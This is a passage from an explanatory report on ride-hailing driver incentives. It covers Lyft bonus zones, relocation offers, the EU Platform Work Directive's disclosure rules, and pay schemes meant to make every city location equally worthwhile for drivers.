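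The gains went mostly to less experienced drivers, which narrowed the gap between them and the veterans. This fits the design, since drivers using the old map needed to know which red zones were worth the trip, while the new offer specified where to go and what they would get. Ong and colleagues don't report whether any driver's income became steadier from week to week.

### Whether the product still exists

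Lyft has since changed the name and some of the rules. The trade site Ridester reports that Personal Power Zones were available until 2022 and that Lyft now concentrates on Bonus Zones. According to Lyft's *Bonus Zones*, a driver unlocks the bonus by entering a pink or purple area, then has to accept and complete her next ride to earn it. She loses it if she goes offline, cancels or misses the request. If the passenger cancels, she keeps the bonus for her next ride, wherever it starts. The basic terms for drivers have barely changed, but Lyft may no longer fund the bonuses through the escrow accounts that Ong and colleagues described in 2021.

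Lyft has also brought back percentage bonuses. Its *Reach your earnings goals faster with Turbo* describes shaded zones where drivers earn at least 10% more during set hours, announced for the week ahead. Another version, Flash Turbo, appears without notice when an area gets busy and disappears or moves when demand drops. Using a percentage for the planned hours fits Garg and Nazerzadeh's result that multipliers work better when surge is long-lasting. Advance notice also lets drivers plan their income around the bonus, which they can't do with a live map.

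### What a $6 bonus is worth

A driver who sees a $6 bonus four miles away would spend $2.80 getting there at 70 cents a mile. If she has a 50% chance of a ride, the bonus is worth $3 on average, which leaves 20 cents before she counts her time. At 15 miles an hour the drive takes 16 minutes, so she would make 75 cents an hour for the drive.

| Chance of a ride | Average bonus | Left after the cost of the drive |
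|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.50 | −$1.30 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $0.20 |
| 75% | $4.50 | $1.70 |
| 100% | $6.00 | $3.20 |

She breaks even if her chance of getting a ride is about 47%, while a driver two streets away gets the same $6 for almost no driving. Under Lyft's current rules an unlocked bonus stays available until her next request, so she only needs to get a ride before she logs off. The chance of that should be well above 50% at a busy hour, but it could easily be lower at the end of an evening or after the crowd has gone.

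The sum leaves out the fare, which may matter more than the bonus. If a driver who normally makes $30 an hour gets a trip ten minutes sooner by moving, the time saved is worth $5. If other drivers got there first, she may wait longer than if she had stayed put. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft's New Streak Zones*, a driver's review of a related Lyft bonus, advises against rushing into a marked zone. A driver who is nearby or already heading there can ignore this advice.

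### When a bonus pays for the platform

Lyft's software first chose which drivers to attract and then worked out the bonuses. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) make both decisions at once, basing the bonuses on the value of the resulting trips. In their model, when the bonus map appears, online drivers may stay where they are, move to a neighbouring zone or stop taking requests. Drivers who are offline or working for a competitor may log on. Each driver who is then matched with a passenger receives the bonus for the zone she is in, wherever the passenger is.

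Raising a zone's bonus by $1 changes the platform's profit by

value of drivers attracted from nearby + value of drivers kept online + value of drivers who log on − $1 for each driver already getting a match there

The first term counts only the improvement over what those drivers would have added elsewhere. The cost in the last term rises if the platform has already spent its bonus budget, because the money then has to come from another zone.

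Three invented zones, each five drivers short, show how this works. In each, an extra $1 brings in 0.4 more drivers on average.

| | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers already getting matches | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Platform's profit on an extra ride | $20 | $20 | $8 |
| Gain from the extra drivers | $8.00 | $8.00 | $3.20 |
| Extra pay to drivers already there | $10.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
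| Change in profit | −$2.00 | +$4.00 | −$0.80 |

The shortage is the same in all three zones, but only Zone B is worth a higher bonus. Zone A has too many drivers who would collect the money without changing what they do, and Zone C's rides earn too little. Xu and colleagues conclude that "local shortage alone is not a sufficient basis for bonus allocation".

In the simulated cities, bonuses raised profit most when drivers were scarce. With one driver for every five requests, the best bonus map raised profit by 62% over paying no bonuses, compared with 13% when there were six drivers for every five requests. Larger budgets had diminishing returns. With half as many drivers as requests, a budget of 300 raised the share of requests served from 46% to 55%, and a budget of 1,200 raised it only to 64%.

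They also tested the method on 2015 New York yellow taxi records for nine two-minute periods spread over morning, mid-morning and late afternoon. Profit was between 2.4% and 8.4% higher than under the best rival method in each period, and about 28% to 37% higher than with no bonuses.

These gains depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how many drivers would log on for a bonus, how strongly drivers would respond and what each ride was worth. The researchers took pickups from taxi records and used drop-offs in the previous minute to estimate where free drivers were. The gains are for the platform, and Xu and colleagues leave drivers' earnings and fairness between areas to future work.

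In the morning example, the highest bonuses fell mainly in central and lower Manhattan. In the evening they spread across Manhattan and into the areas around it. This is probably because requests are dense there, so an extra driver almost always has a passenger close by. Yellow taxis also made most of their pickups in Manhattan, so the data contain little of the demand elsewhere. Fares can't explain the pattern, because the researchers gave every ride the same value apart from a deduction for long pickups.

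### Bonuses attached to a single trip

Some platforms add the extra money to a particular request, so drivers don't have to travel to a zone first in the hope of earning it. *D3-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Didi, developed with data from 133 Brazilian cities where the company broadcasts requests to nearby drivers. Every few minutes, the software sets one number for the whole city, aiming to keep total subsidies below a fixed share of revenue. A formula then turns this number into a bonus for each request, and every driver who sees the request gets the same offer.

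In a week-long test in one city in February 2026, the new software led to 1.59% more completed rides and 2.31% more driver revenue than Didi's existing subsidy system, under the same spending cap. Didi split the test by request, so both systems drew on the same drivers, and some of the gain may have come from rides that drivers would otherwise have completed under the old system.

The bonus is proportional to the revenue from the trip, up to a limit. If a $20 trip gets $2 extra, a $10 trip gets $1. The formula adds nothing for a long pickup, so a short, cheap ride in a district fifteen minutes from the nearest driver gets a small bonus, even though this kind of trip most needs a subsidy.

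### Whether surge-funded bonuses leave out quiet areas

If passengers' surge payments fund the bonuses, places with little surge should get little bonus money, even if their residents wait a long time for rides. Ong and colleagues did not test this directly, but several details of their system support it.

Even in a city with large gains from the scheme, the great majority of randomly sampled moments had no surge-priced rides and therefore no budget for bonuses. Money could move between accounts only over a short distance, so surge in a busy district could benefit a neighbouring suburb but not one on the far side of the city. Residents who have stopped opening the app contribute nothing to these accounts.

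Lyft's use of the money also suits busy places better. A surge payment arrives when a passenger already has a driver, so the bonus it funds can help only the next passenger. This works where one request usually means another will follow within minutes. In a suburb with three requests an hour, the next request may not come for twenty minutes, and a driver attracted by the bonus has nobody to pick up.

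However, bonuses in a quiet area don't need much money. One surge-priced ride there might bring in $4, enough for a $4 bonus if only one driver has to come. Ong and colleagues found that when drivers were few, a single bonus of about $3 could raise the share of app users who ended up taking a ride by a few percentage points. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a bonus is also cheap in a zone where few drivers are getting matches, since hardly anyone collects it without having moved there.

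A platform could also stop tying bonuses to surge and pay them from a single citywide budget instead. Xu and colleagues' model does this, but its morning bonuses still went mainly to Manhattan because the platform aimed to get the most profit from that budget. Changing where the money comes from is therefore unlikely to help quiet districts much unless the platform, or a city that regulates it, also sets a target for service there.

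So the inference probably holds for low-demand areas, where an extra driver has too few passengers to serve, but it doesn't extend to every underserved area. A poor but densely populated district can have plenty of surge, and its account would fill up like any other. Lyft could settle the matter by using its own records to compare bonus money per request with average pickup times in each district. If the districts with the longest waits received the least money per request, the bonuses would be failing to reach the riders who wait longest.

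## Direct offers to relocate: what they pay and who accepts

A relocation offer pays a driver for the drive itself, unlike a zone bonus, which pays only if a ride follows. The driver sees a destination and an amount, and if she accepts, she gets the money on arrival.

Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated a day of these offers in Manhattan. In their model, each offer goes to one idle driver, and if she declines, the software passes it to another in the same zone. A driver who accepts can't receive ride requests until she arrives, while a driver who makes the same trip without the payment can pick up a passenger on the way. The payment therefore has to cover both fuel and the requests she might miss.

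### Reacting to lost requests or planning on a forecast

Reactive repositioning responds to requests that the platform has just failed to serve. In Wang and Fielbaum's version, the software counts each zone's lost requests every ten minutes and pairs them with idle drivers to minimize total driving time. Drivers already in the zone cover what they can without an offer, and each remaining lost request leads to one offer to a driver elsewhere.

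Anticipatory repositioning software uses data from earlier days to forecast how many requests each zone will get over the next half hour, and compares that with the number of drivers who are there or on their way. It looks for the moves that would bring in the most commission after relocation payments, makes the offers that are due now, and redoes the plan ten minutes later.

Suppose a theatre empties at 10:20 pm and twelve people can't get a car. A reactive plan sends up to twelve drivers at 10:30, but by the time they arrive, much of the crowd has found another way home. An anticipatory plan could have sent drivers at 10:10 if the theatre empties at the same time on other weeknights, but it would miss a one-off concert.

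A reactive plan pays a driver to move to the site of each lost request, as long as drivers are available, regardless of what the next ride there is worth. An anticipatory plan makes an offer only when the expected commission exceeds the payment. If a move costs $3 and the platform keeps $3.60 of a typical $12 fare, the driver gets an offer when she is expected to complete one extra ride. If the expected average is only 0.8 of a ride, the expected commission is $2.88 and she gets no offer.

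Researchers developed the anticipatory method largely for fleets of self-driving cars, which go wherever the software sends them. Wang and Fielbaum point out that almost all research on repositioning assumes human drivers do the same.

### What an offer pays

In the Manhattan model, the payment depends on the distance and on how short of drivers the destination is:

payment = 0.25 × fare per kilometre at the destination × distance

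fare per kilometre = $4.32 × (1 + shortage)

The shortage is the share of a zone's requests over the last five minutes that its available drivers, including those about to arrive, could not cover. It runs from 0, when there are enough drivers, to 1, when there are none.

Suppose a zone has received 13 requests and has seven drivers available or about to arrive. The shortage is 6/13, or 0.46, which raises the fare to $6.31 a kilometre. A driver 2.11 kilometres away gets an offer of 0.25 × $6.31 × 2.11 = $3.33. The drive takes nine and a half minutes and costs her 49 cents at the model's 23 cents a kilometre, so she keeps $2.84, or about $18 an hour. Her 70% share for carrying a passenger the same distance at the same fare would be $9.32. Wang and Fielbaum set the rates so that an offer always covers the cost of driving but never pays as much as carrying a passenger.

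The driver earns nothing while she waits at the destination. If she waits ten minutes for a ride, her $2.84 covers 19.5 minutes, which is less than $9 an hour. If she waits 20 minutes, she makes less than $6 an hour.

Whether she should accept depends on when her next ride would come if she stayed. The average driver in the model made about $34 an hour after driving costs under the reactive plan, so $2.84 makes up for getting her next ride about five minutes later. Moving to a zone short of drivers will often get her a ride sooner. But the shortage figure comes from the last few minutes, and the shortage may be gone by the time she arrives.

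### A day when every driver complies

Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers on Manhattan's road network, divided into 29 zones. The passengers came from a 15% sample of yellow taxi records for Wednesday 23 March 2016, giving 52,461 requests between 4 am and midnight. In the benchmark, drivers accept every ride and relocation offer, and never relocate without one.

| Every driver complies | Reactive plan | Anticipatory plan |
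|---|---|---|
| Platform's profit for the day | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Share of requests served | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Relocation offers accepted | 2,508 | 1,016 |
| Average payment per offer | $6.20 | $3.20 |
| Average driver's net income | $592 | $520 |
| Net income, 10th to 90th percentile | $513 to $672 | $284 to $685 |

The platform does equally well under either plan. It spends about $12,300 more on offers under the reactive plan but earns almost exactly that much back in commission on the extra rides.

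Drivers do much better under the reactive plan, with average net income $72 higher. They receive about $25 in relocation pay and earn about $57 more from fares, but spend about $10 more on driving. Net income is what remains after driving costs and a charge of $4.64 for each hour online.

The gap is widest among the lowest earners. Under the anticipatory plan, a driver at the 10th percentile makes $14.20 an hour over the twenty-hour day, 45% less than under the reactive plan. The top earners make about the same under both. The anticipatory plan sends few offers, so a complying driver who finishes a ride somewhere quiet tends to stay there. Between 6 pm and midnight, the share of complying drivers who have been waiting more than half an hour rises from about 15% to about 40%. Under the reactive plan, it stays at 8% or below from 8 am onwards.

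Some of this spread is one day's luck, but much of it would remain over a month for drivers who always start in the same quiet district. A platform that considered only profit would have no reason to prefer either plan, but the choice largely determines how little drivers earn on their worst days.

### The right to know the rules

Real drivers can turn offers down, and what they know about the rules affects which ones they refuse. Wang and Fielbaum's main experiment tests what happens when drivers learn the rules, and it is modelled on a new law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, sets minimum standards for work through apps. Under Article 9, platforms must give workers a written explanation, in clear and plain language, that covers:

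- the kinds of decision that their software makes or supports;
- the data and main parameters it uses, and how much weight each has;
- how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions.

The article covers self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive's definition of automated decisions includes decisions about earnings and the price of individual jobs, so it should cover the rules behind relocation payments. Workers must get a concise version of the required information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version, and Article 11 entitles them to an explanation of any individual decision.

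A platform can comply without publishing its formulas, but it would still have to disclose whether a driver's record of accepting low offers affects her later offers, if that is one of the main parameters. The dispute over personalised pay centres on this question.

EU governments had to pass national laws implementing the directive by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article based on the same report, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

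Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law to implement the directive by 1 December, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). France had begun drafting, but its labour minister had said it would be late. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Most drivers in the EU therefore can't yet rely on a national law for this information. The directive doesn't cover Britain.

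### What happened when drivers knew the rules

Wang and Fielbaum modelled drivers who can refuse rides and relocation offers. A language model called Jev made each driver's decisions, with the goal of maximising her own net income. Every 15 minutes that a driver was idle, it also chose whether she should stay or drive unpaid to another zone. It had data on fares, idle drivers and recent requests in every zone, and on the usual demand at that hour.

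The researchers ran the day twice under each plan, once without explaining the rules to the drivers and once giving them six plain-language paragraphs, written to the standard of Article 9, on how the platform matches rides, sets fares and decides on relocation offers. In a separate test, Jev answered all 17 questions about the rules correctly.

| | Reactive, rules hidden | Reactive, rules disclosed | Anticipatory, rules hidden | Anticipatory, rules disclosed |
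|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offers accepted | 22% | 75% | 19% | 73% |
| Relocation pay per driver | $16.01 | $22.88 | $4.15 | $5.39 |
| Platform's profit | $148,040 | $142,620 | $150,960 | $151,290 |
| Change in driver income after disclosure | | −$2.80 | | +$4.70 |

Acceptance more than tripled under both plans, but drivers' incomes changed by less than 1%. Under the reactive plan, drivers on average received about $7 more in relocation pay and about $9 less from their share of fares. They completed slightly fewer and shorter rides. Fares also dropped a little, because the software counts a driver who accepts an offer as supply at her destination, which lowers the measured shortage there.

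Almost half of the increase in reactive payments came after 8 pm, when the software sent drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak. Few new passengers appeared there, so drivers were paid for the move but then waited without pay.

The platform lost 3.7% of its profit under the reactive plan. While the rules were hidden, drivers refused most offers but often made the same moves without pay, and about 930 unpaid moves a day matched moves in the platform's plan. Once drivers knew how the offers worked, they accepted them. The platform lost no profit under the anticipatory plan, which paid only for moves whose expected revenue exceeded their cost.

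Wang and Fielbaum call the anticipatory plan a "win-win-win" because drivers' income, the platform's profit and the share of requests served all rose by 10–12%. These gains are relative to the same plan with complying drivers, which left many of them idle. Drivers still earned more under the reactive plan in every version of the experiment, though the gap shrank from 12% when everyone complied to 3.9% when the rules were hidden and 2.6% when they were disclosed. The platform benefited most clearly from the anticipatory plan, making 6.1% more than under the reactive plan once drivers knew the rules.

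The wording of the rules may partly explain the jump in acceptance. Wang and Fielbaum describe the text as containing no formulas or numbers, but the Manhattan version states that an offer pays a quarter of the destination's rate per kilometre and always more than the drive costs. Article 9 may not require platforms to be this specific, and drivers given only a list of parameters would have less reason to accept.

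### How real drivers might differ

The simulated drivers can't log off, so all 500 work for twenty hours. A real driver stuck in a quiet zone at 10 pm can go home, and probably would if facing a whole evening at $14 an hour. Requests also stay the same no matter how high fares go.

The results also depend on which language model simulates the drivers. In a smaller test with ten drivers and three zones, Wang and Fielbaum compared Jev with Claude Haiku 5.5, a reasoning model. Haiku's drivers relocated on their own far more. Under the anticipatory plan with the rules hidden, they earned 41% less than complying drivers, while Jev's earned 16% less. Both models' drivers earned more when the rules were disclosed, but the gain ranged from about 3% to 50% depending on the model and the plan. The Manhattan runs used only Jev, so the direction of their results is more reliable than the size.

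Human drivers also care about where they go. For *i-Rebalance*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) interviewed 99 Didi drivers in China about moves they might make. The researchers ordered rides from 11 places, such as hospitals and business centres, asked each driver to park, and paid 12 yuan for up to 20 minutes of questions. Each driver looked at three maps of the city. For each map, they imagined being in the central square with no passenger and ranked the nine nearest squares, including the central one, by where they would rather go next. They then answered ten questions about whether they would follow a recommendation to go to one of the squares, given an expected income of 6 to 16 yuan.

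Drivers were more likely to accept a recommendation if it promised more income or matched their own preferences. Those who said they usually followed the app's instructions also accepted more often. In the fitted model, a square one place lower in a driver's ranking needs about 1.5 yuan more expected income to be equally attractive. If a driver has an 80% chance of accepting a move to her first choice, she has about a 41% chance of accepting a move to her fifth choice at the same income. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 6 yuan more, which is about two-fifths of the 14.6 yuan that drivers reported earning per ride on average.

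These answers are hypothetical, and the drivers gave them to someone sitting in their car. The questions also described the income a driver could expect after moving, so the study measures how drivers respond to advice. A guaranteed payment for the drive might persuade more of them. Still, drivers probably do have strong preferences about places, and Wang and Fielbaum's payment rule does not account for them. A district that most drivers dislike would need higher offers than one they know well, even if both were equally short of cars.

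Preferences also affect whom a platform should ask first. Suppose two zones, one of them at a hospital, each need a driver. Lena would go to either, but Omar would go only to the hospital. If the software sends Lena to the hospital first, Omar refuses the other zone and nobody goes there. Chen and colleagues built software that chooses the order of recommendations as well as the destinations. In a simulation based on taxi routes, it raised drivers' acceptance by 38% and their total income by about 10%. Because the income figure combines all drivers, those who went to the less popular zones may not have shared in the gain.

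Distance also discourages drivers from relocating. For *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022) surveyed 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. Drivers imagined they had just dropped off a passenger and chose between waiting nearby, driving to a surge area, driving to a busy area with normal fares, and going wherever they thought best. The surge bonus varied from $1 to $3 and the drive from 5 to 20 minutes.

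The estimates imply that an extra $1 of surge makes up for about nine more minutes of driving, or roughly $7 an hour. This is surprisingly little, since the driver gets the surge money only if she finds a passenger. By that standard, Wang and Fielbaum's offer of $3.33 for a drive of under ten minutes is generous. But the $7 estimate may well be too low, because people answering an online survey don't pay for fuel.

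Drivers who imagined a drop-off in the city centre had about 38% higher odds of choosing to wait there than those who imagined one in a suburb. The difference disappeared in a second set of questions, which added a guaranteed bonus for going to a busy area, the prospect of a pre-booked ride near the drop-off point, and information about traffic. One possible reason is that drivers leave suburbs because they expect a long wait, and a pre-booked ride removes that worry. If so, a platform could keep more drivers in an outlying area by booking rides ahead than by paying others to drive there.

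### Whether moving pays better than staying

The Manhattan simulation compares drivers who moved with similar drivers who stayed, but the moves were unpaid. Only some of the 500 drivers in this comparison used Jev, and the rest complied with the platform. Wang and Fielbaum compared each driver's earnings in the two hours after Jev moved her with those of complying drivers in the zone she had left. They sorted zones by how often an idle driver there got a ride within 15 minutes.

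| Zone the driver left | Extra earnings, reactive plan | Extra earnings, anticipatory plan |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (30% or fewer got a ride) | $13 to $15 | about $27 |
| Middling | $3 to $4 | $9 to $11 |
| Busy (more than 70% got a ride) | −$1.70 to $0.10 | $2 to $3 |

The average driver took in roughly $70 over two hours, so the gain from leaving a poor zone was large by comparison. About two-thirds of the moves started in busy zones, where leaving brought almost no gain. All these amounts are before driving costs, which would reduce the gain from a three-kilometre move by about 70 cents.

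The comparison probably overstates the value of the move itself, because Jev's drivers also kept choosing when to move again over the two hours, while the complying drivers waited for instructions. A human driver who stays in a quiet zone can still leave twenty minutes later.

The gain also shrinks as more drivers move. With 100 of Jev's drivers, each made $87 to $90 more a day under the anticipatory plan than she would have by complying. With 500, each made $51 to $56 more. Under the reactive plan, the gain fell from $7–$21 to at most $3. Part of the gain under the reactive plan came from the complying drivers, who each lost $3 to $7 a day in the mixed fleets. Few unserved passengers were within reach of idle drivers under that plan, so drivers who moved mostly took rides that others would have had. Under the anticipatory plan, each unpaid move added about one ride citywide, and the complying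 drivers gained slightly too.

Relocation payments may achieve nothing where drivers already go where the platform wants them. A 2026 model of strategic relocation by Wang, Lin and colleagues, which Wang and Fielbaum cite, identifies conditions in which this happens. The 930 free moves a day in Manhattan are an example. A driver who accepts an offer in that situation gains the payment, but passengers get no better service.

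Simulations can't show how much offers raise real drivers' incomes. Jiao and colleagues reported in 2021 on Didi's field testing of repositioning. Such a test is useful to drivers if it compares the hourly income of those who received offers with that of similar drivers who didn't, after vehicle costs and counting time spent waiting at the destination.

### Offers to outlying districts

Manhattan has no outlying districts in this model, and the average ride is only 2.78 kilometres, but the payment rule suggests how offers would work further out. The platform keeps 30% of each fare and pays drivers 25% of the fare rate for the distance they relocate. One extra ride therefore covers the relocation payment only if it is at least five-sixths as long as the drive to get there. For an average ride, that limits the drive to about 3.3 kilometres.

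An anticipatory plan would send a driver further only if she was likely to get several rides, or one long one. The plan also covers only the next half hour, so the platform would never pay for a thirty-minute drive, however many passengers were waiting at the other end. A platform could change this by planning over a longer period, or by valuing rides in underserved areas at more than their commission.

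The reactive plan has no such test, so it could pay for a long drive to reach a single lost request. But it minimizes total driving, so the most distant requests tend to go uncovered when there are fewer idle drivers than lost requests, which is also when people in outlying districts are most likely to need an extra car.

A driver who did get such an offer could still earn less than average by accepting it. With the shortage at its maximum, the rule pays $2.16 a kilometre, so a ten-kilometre drive brings in $21.60, or $19.30 after driving costs. At 20 kilometres an hour the drive takes half an hour, so she earns more than the average hourly rate. If she then finds no passenger and drives back empty, she is left with $17 for the hour, half of what the average driver in the model earned.

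## Pay that makes every location equally worthwhile

A relocation offer pays only for the drive, so a driver can end up worse off by accepting it. To prevent this, the payment would also have to cover her lower expected earnings at the destination. Labour economists call this kind of payment a compensating differential, the extra pay that persuades someone to take a job with a drawback, such as a risk of injury or layoff, over a similar job without it. An attractive job has a negative differential, because people will do it for less. For a driver, the drawback is being in a place with few trips, and the differential is the amount that makes her as willing to be there as anywhere else.

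### What a place is worth to a driver

Lyft's dispatch score already includes an estimate of what an average driver will go on to earn from a given place. Rheingans-Yoo, Kominers and colleagues (2019), in *Ridesharing with Driver Location Preferences*, express a similar value as an equation. Their model has a fixed set of locations and equal periods of time. In each period the platform sends a driver from location i to some location j, with or without a passenger, and pays her for the move. Her expected future earnings from location i are

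V(i) = Σ q(i, j) × [c(i, j) + δ × V(j)] + B(i)

where the sum runs over every location j, q is the chance that the platform sends her there, and c is what it pays for the move. The discount factor δ is just below 1, because later money is worth slightly less. B is what it is worth to her to start a period in the location she likes best, and it is zero everywhere else. In words, the value of a place is the average, over everywhere she might go next, of the pay for getting there plus what she can expect from then on.

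Every location is equally worthwhile when V(i) is the same for all of them. A driver then has no reason to avoid an area or to refuse a trip because of where it ends.

In the earlier example of a trip to the edge, the unpaid drive back makes being at the edge worth $15 less than being in the centre. The platform could add $15 to every trip that ends there, or it could pay drivers for their time at the edge and on the drive back. Either would close the $12 gap in that example, but only paying for time helps a driver who starts her shift at the edge.

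### A flat rate for every period

Rheingans-Yoo and colleagues pay for time. Their rule is

c(i, j) = W − B(i)

where W is a constant amount per period. The driver gets it whether she carries a passenger or relocates empty, and wherever she goes. In her preferred location, the platform subtracts what being there is worth to her.

Suppose each period lasts 15 minutes, W is $9 and δ is 0.99. A driver who can expect $9 now and in every later period has earnings worth $900 today, and the equation holds in every location because $9 + 0.99 × $900 = $900. If she values being in the centre at $1 per period, the platform pays her $8 there, and the total is still $8 + $1 + $891 = $900.

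The table compares two central trips with a trip to the edge and an empty return. Each leg takes one period. The first row shows a platform that pays $9 a ride and nothing for empty driving.

| | Two central trips | Trip to the edge, empty return |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for rides only | $18 | $9 |
| Pay at $9 a period | $18 | $18 |
| Pay for a driver who prefers the centre | $16 | $17 |
| Value to her of starting in the centre | $2 | $1 |
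| Her total | $18 | $18 |

A driver who prefers the edge would get $9 for the trip out and $8 for the return, plus $1 in value from starting a period where she likes to be.

For drivers who go where the platform sends them, this is close to a wage of $36 an hour. They can decline to work in a location and drive elsewhere, but they earn nothing for that period. They can't pick trips by destination.

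The platform has to ask drivers which location they prefer, and they have a reason to lie. Suppose Rosa prefers the centre but names the edge. She is then paid $9 in the centre, plus the $1 that being there is worth to her, and $8 at the edge. She gains if she spends more time in the centre than at the edge. The researchers' full system prevents this by giving drivers at least as many periods in the location they named as in any other. It also charges a penalty the first time a driver declines to work and heads for a place she didn't name. In the model, honest drivers never pay the penalty. The researchers prove that the platform doesn't need the penalty if it can recruit as many drivers as it likes, or if demand is the same on every route.

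### Paying more per ride where rides are scarce

A platform that pays only for rides can also make every location equally worthwhile, by paying more per ride in places where drivers often go without one. Bimpikis, Candogan and Saban (2019), in *Spatial Pricing in Ride-Sharing Networks*, whose model Rheingans-Yoo and colleagues adapted, use this formula in a proof:

pay per ride = W × drivers in the location ÷ rides starting there

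If ten drivers share six $15 rides, each driver has a 60% chance of getting a ride and can expect to earn $9. The platform spends $90, the same as if it paid all ten drivers $9.

Bimpikis and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform paying this way can make as much profit as under any other pay that varies by pickup location. Another payment rule in the paper earns the same profit but leaves drivers worse off in places with more drivers than rides, so a platform that cares only about profit has no reason to choose the equal version. The loss to those drivers is limited because they can always leave and lose only one period's pay. If drivers stay online for ten periods on average, the worst location is worth at most 10% less to them than the best.

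A fixed commission makes it harder to pay more where rides are scarce, because it ties the driver's pay to the fare. It doesn't reduce the platform's profit when demand is balanced, which roughly means that each location has as many people wanting to leave as wanting to arrive. Bimpikis and colleagues find that it also causes no loss in a city with one centre and identical suburbs, despite the unbalanced demand there. In a three-location city they construct, however, a fixed commission lowers profit by between 9% and 16.5%, depending on how long drivers stay online. Riders in the first location all want to go to the second, where almost nobody wants a ride back. The third has twice as many riders as the first, and they all travel within it.

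This example uses invented numbers to show where the loss comes from. The fare for a ride out of the first location has to cover two periods of the driver's time, because the driver comes back empty, while the fare for a ride within the third has to cover only one. If riders' willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $40, the most profitable fare is halfway between the driver's pay and $40.

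| | First location, empty return | Third location, steady rides |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed per ride | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| Most profitable fare | $29.00 | $24.50 |
| Driver's share of the fare | 62% | 37% |

If the platform gives drivers 37% everywhere, a ride from the first location pays less than $11 and drivers stop serving it. If it gives them 62%, rides in the third location pay about $15. More drivers then work there until longer waits bring average pay back to $9 a period, so the platform is in effect paying for the waiting. It can reduce the loss by adjusting fares, but not eliminate it.

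In the model, the platform bears this loss because drivers who join earn what they could have earned elsewhere under either scheme. Uber now sets fares and drivers' pay separately, so it can pay more where drivers often return without a passenger, but it isn't required to. Chicago's 2023 fares showed no sign of this extra pay.

A platform can pay drivers more for outlying trips without charging the people who live there higher fares. Selcuk and Gokpinar, in *Incentivizing flexible workers in the gig economy*, simulated four combinations of fixed and location-specific fares and commissions, using Uber ride patterns from New York and Los Angeles. A single fare per mile with commissions that varied by location earned the platform almost as much as varying both. Fixed commissions cost the platform more in Los Angeles, where trip lengths and traffic flows are more uneven. They also tended to attract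 more drivers than the platform could keep busy.

### Equal pay for drivers who start together

Other researchers compensate drivers through the price of each trip. *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) addresses the problem that drivers decline trips to quiet suburbs because surge pay depends on the pickup point but not on their prospects at the destination. In its system, the price depends on the pickup point, the destination and the time. The software plans a short period ahead, perhaps half an hour, and recalculates whenever a driver departs from the plan.

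With such pay, two drivers who are free in the same place at the same time have the same expected earnings after costs, whichever trips they get. Economists call this outcome envy-free. It removes the advantage of getting a lucky dispatch or knowing from experience which trips to refuse.

In one example, it is 9:50 pm and a football game is about to end. Two drivers are at the stadium and a third is in a neighbouring district. If the software balances only current supply and demand, it sends the stadium drivers away on cheap trips just before the crowd comes out. In the paper's units, one of them could make at most 5 after costs by complying, and 25 by refusing and waiting. Under the planned prices, the stadium drivers wait, the third brings a rider towards the stadium, and all three make 50.

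The third driver does as well as the others because she can reach the stadium in time. A driver who started too far away would probably make less, but the outcome would still be envy-free because the condition compares only drivers in the same place.

Many sets of prices can satisfy this condition, and Ma and colleagues choose the one that gives drivers the least. They prove that each driver then does best by accepting every dispatch, whereas recalculating with the most generous prices can give drivers a reason to refuse. Under the lowest prices, a driver's earnings after costs equal the value that one more driver in her position would add. If three drivers are waiting in a suburb with two requests, a fourth would add only what she could earn by leaving, so the three already there can expect only that amount.

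Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing*, separate what riders pay from what drivers receive. Their example is Wuhan, where taxi drivers used to refuse trips across the Yangtze because of traffic on the bridges. A trip along one bank has a fare of 20 and costs the driver 10, while a trip across the river has a fare of 10 and costs the driver 8. If each driver kept the fare, one would clear 10 and the other 2. The platform pools the 30 in fares and pays the drivers 16 and 14, so that each clears 6.

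The general rule is

pay = cost of the drive + P(start) − P(end)

where P is what a driver can still expect to clear from a given place and time. If the centre has a P of $30 and the edge $10, a driver sent from one to the other gets $20 on top of her costs. She then has $10 left to look forward to, so she clears $30 in all, like every other driver who started in the centre. A driver who begins at the edge clears $10. The extra money goes to drivers the platform sends to the edge, not to those who were already there.

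Zhao and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of 13,411 drivers, using Didi records from Chengdu for 8 am to 1 pm. Without redistribution, a driver's net income typically differed from the mean for drivers with the same starting point by 17% of the overall average. The figure was 11% with half as many drivers and 24% with twice as many. The payment rule cut this difference to zero.

This measure cannot detect a gap between centre and edge, as four invented drivers show.

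| Driver starts in | Net income before | Net income after |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | $40 | $30 |
| Centre | $20 | $30 |
| Edge | $12 | $10 |
| Edge | $8 | $10 |

The researchers' measure falls from 36% to zero, while the Gini coefficient falls only from about 0.33 to 0.25. The remaining inequality is entirely between the centre and the edge.

The rule doesn't require such a gap, because fares are pooled across the whole city and the platform could give more of the pool to drivers who start at the edge. But when several payment plans meet the conditions, the software picks the one that keeps drivers' pay closest to riders' fares, so pay will tend to stay low in districts with low fares. As in the model with unpaid moves, the gap can't exceed what it costs a driver to leave. That cost may be small for someone who ends up at the edge once a month, but a driver who lives there pays it at the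 start of every shift.

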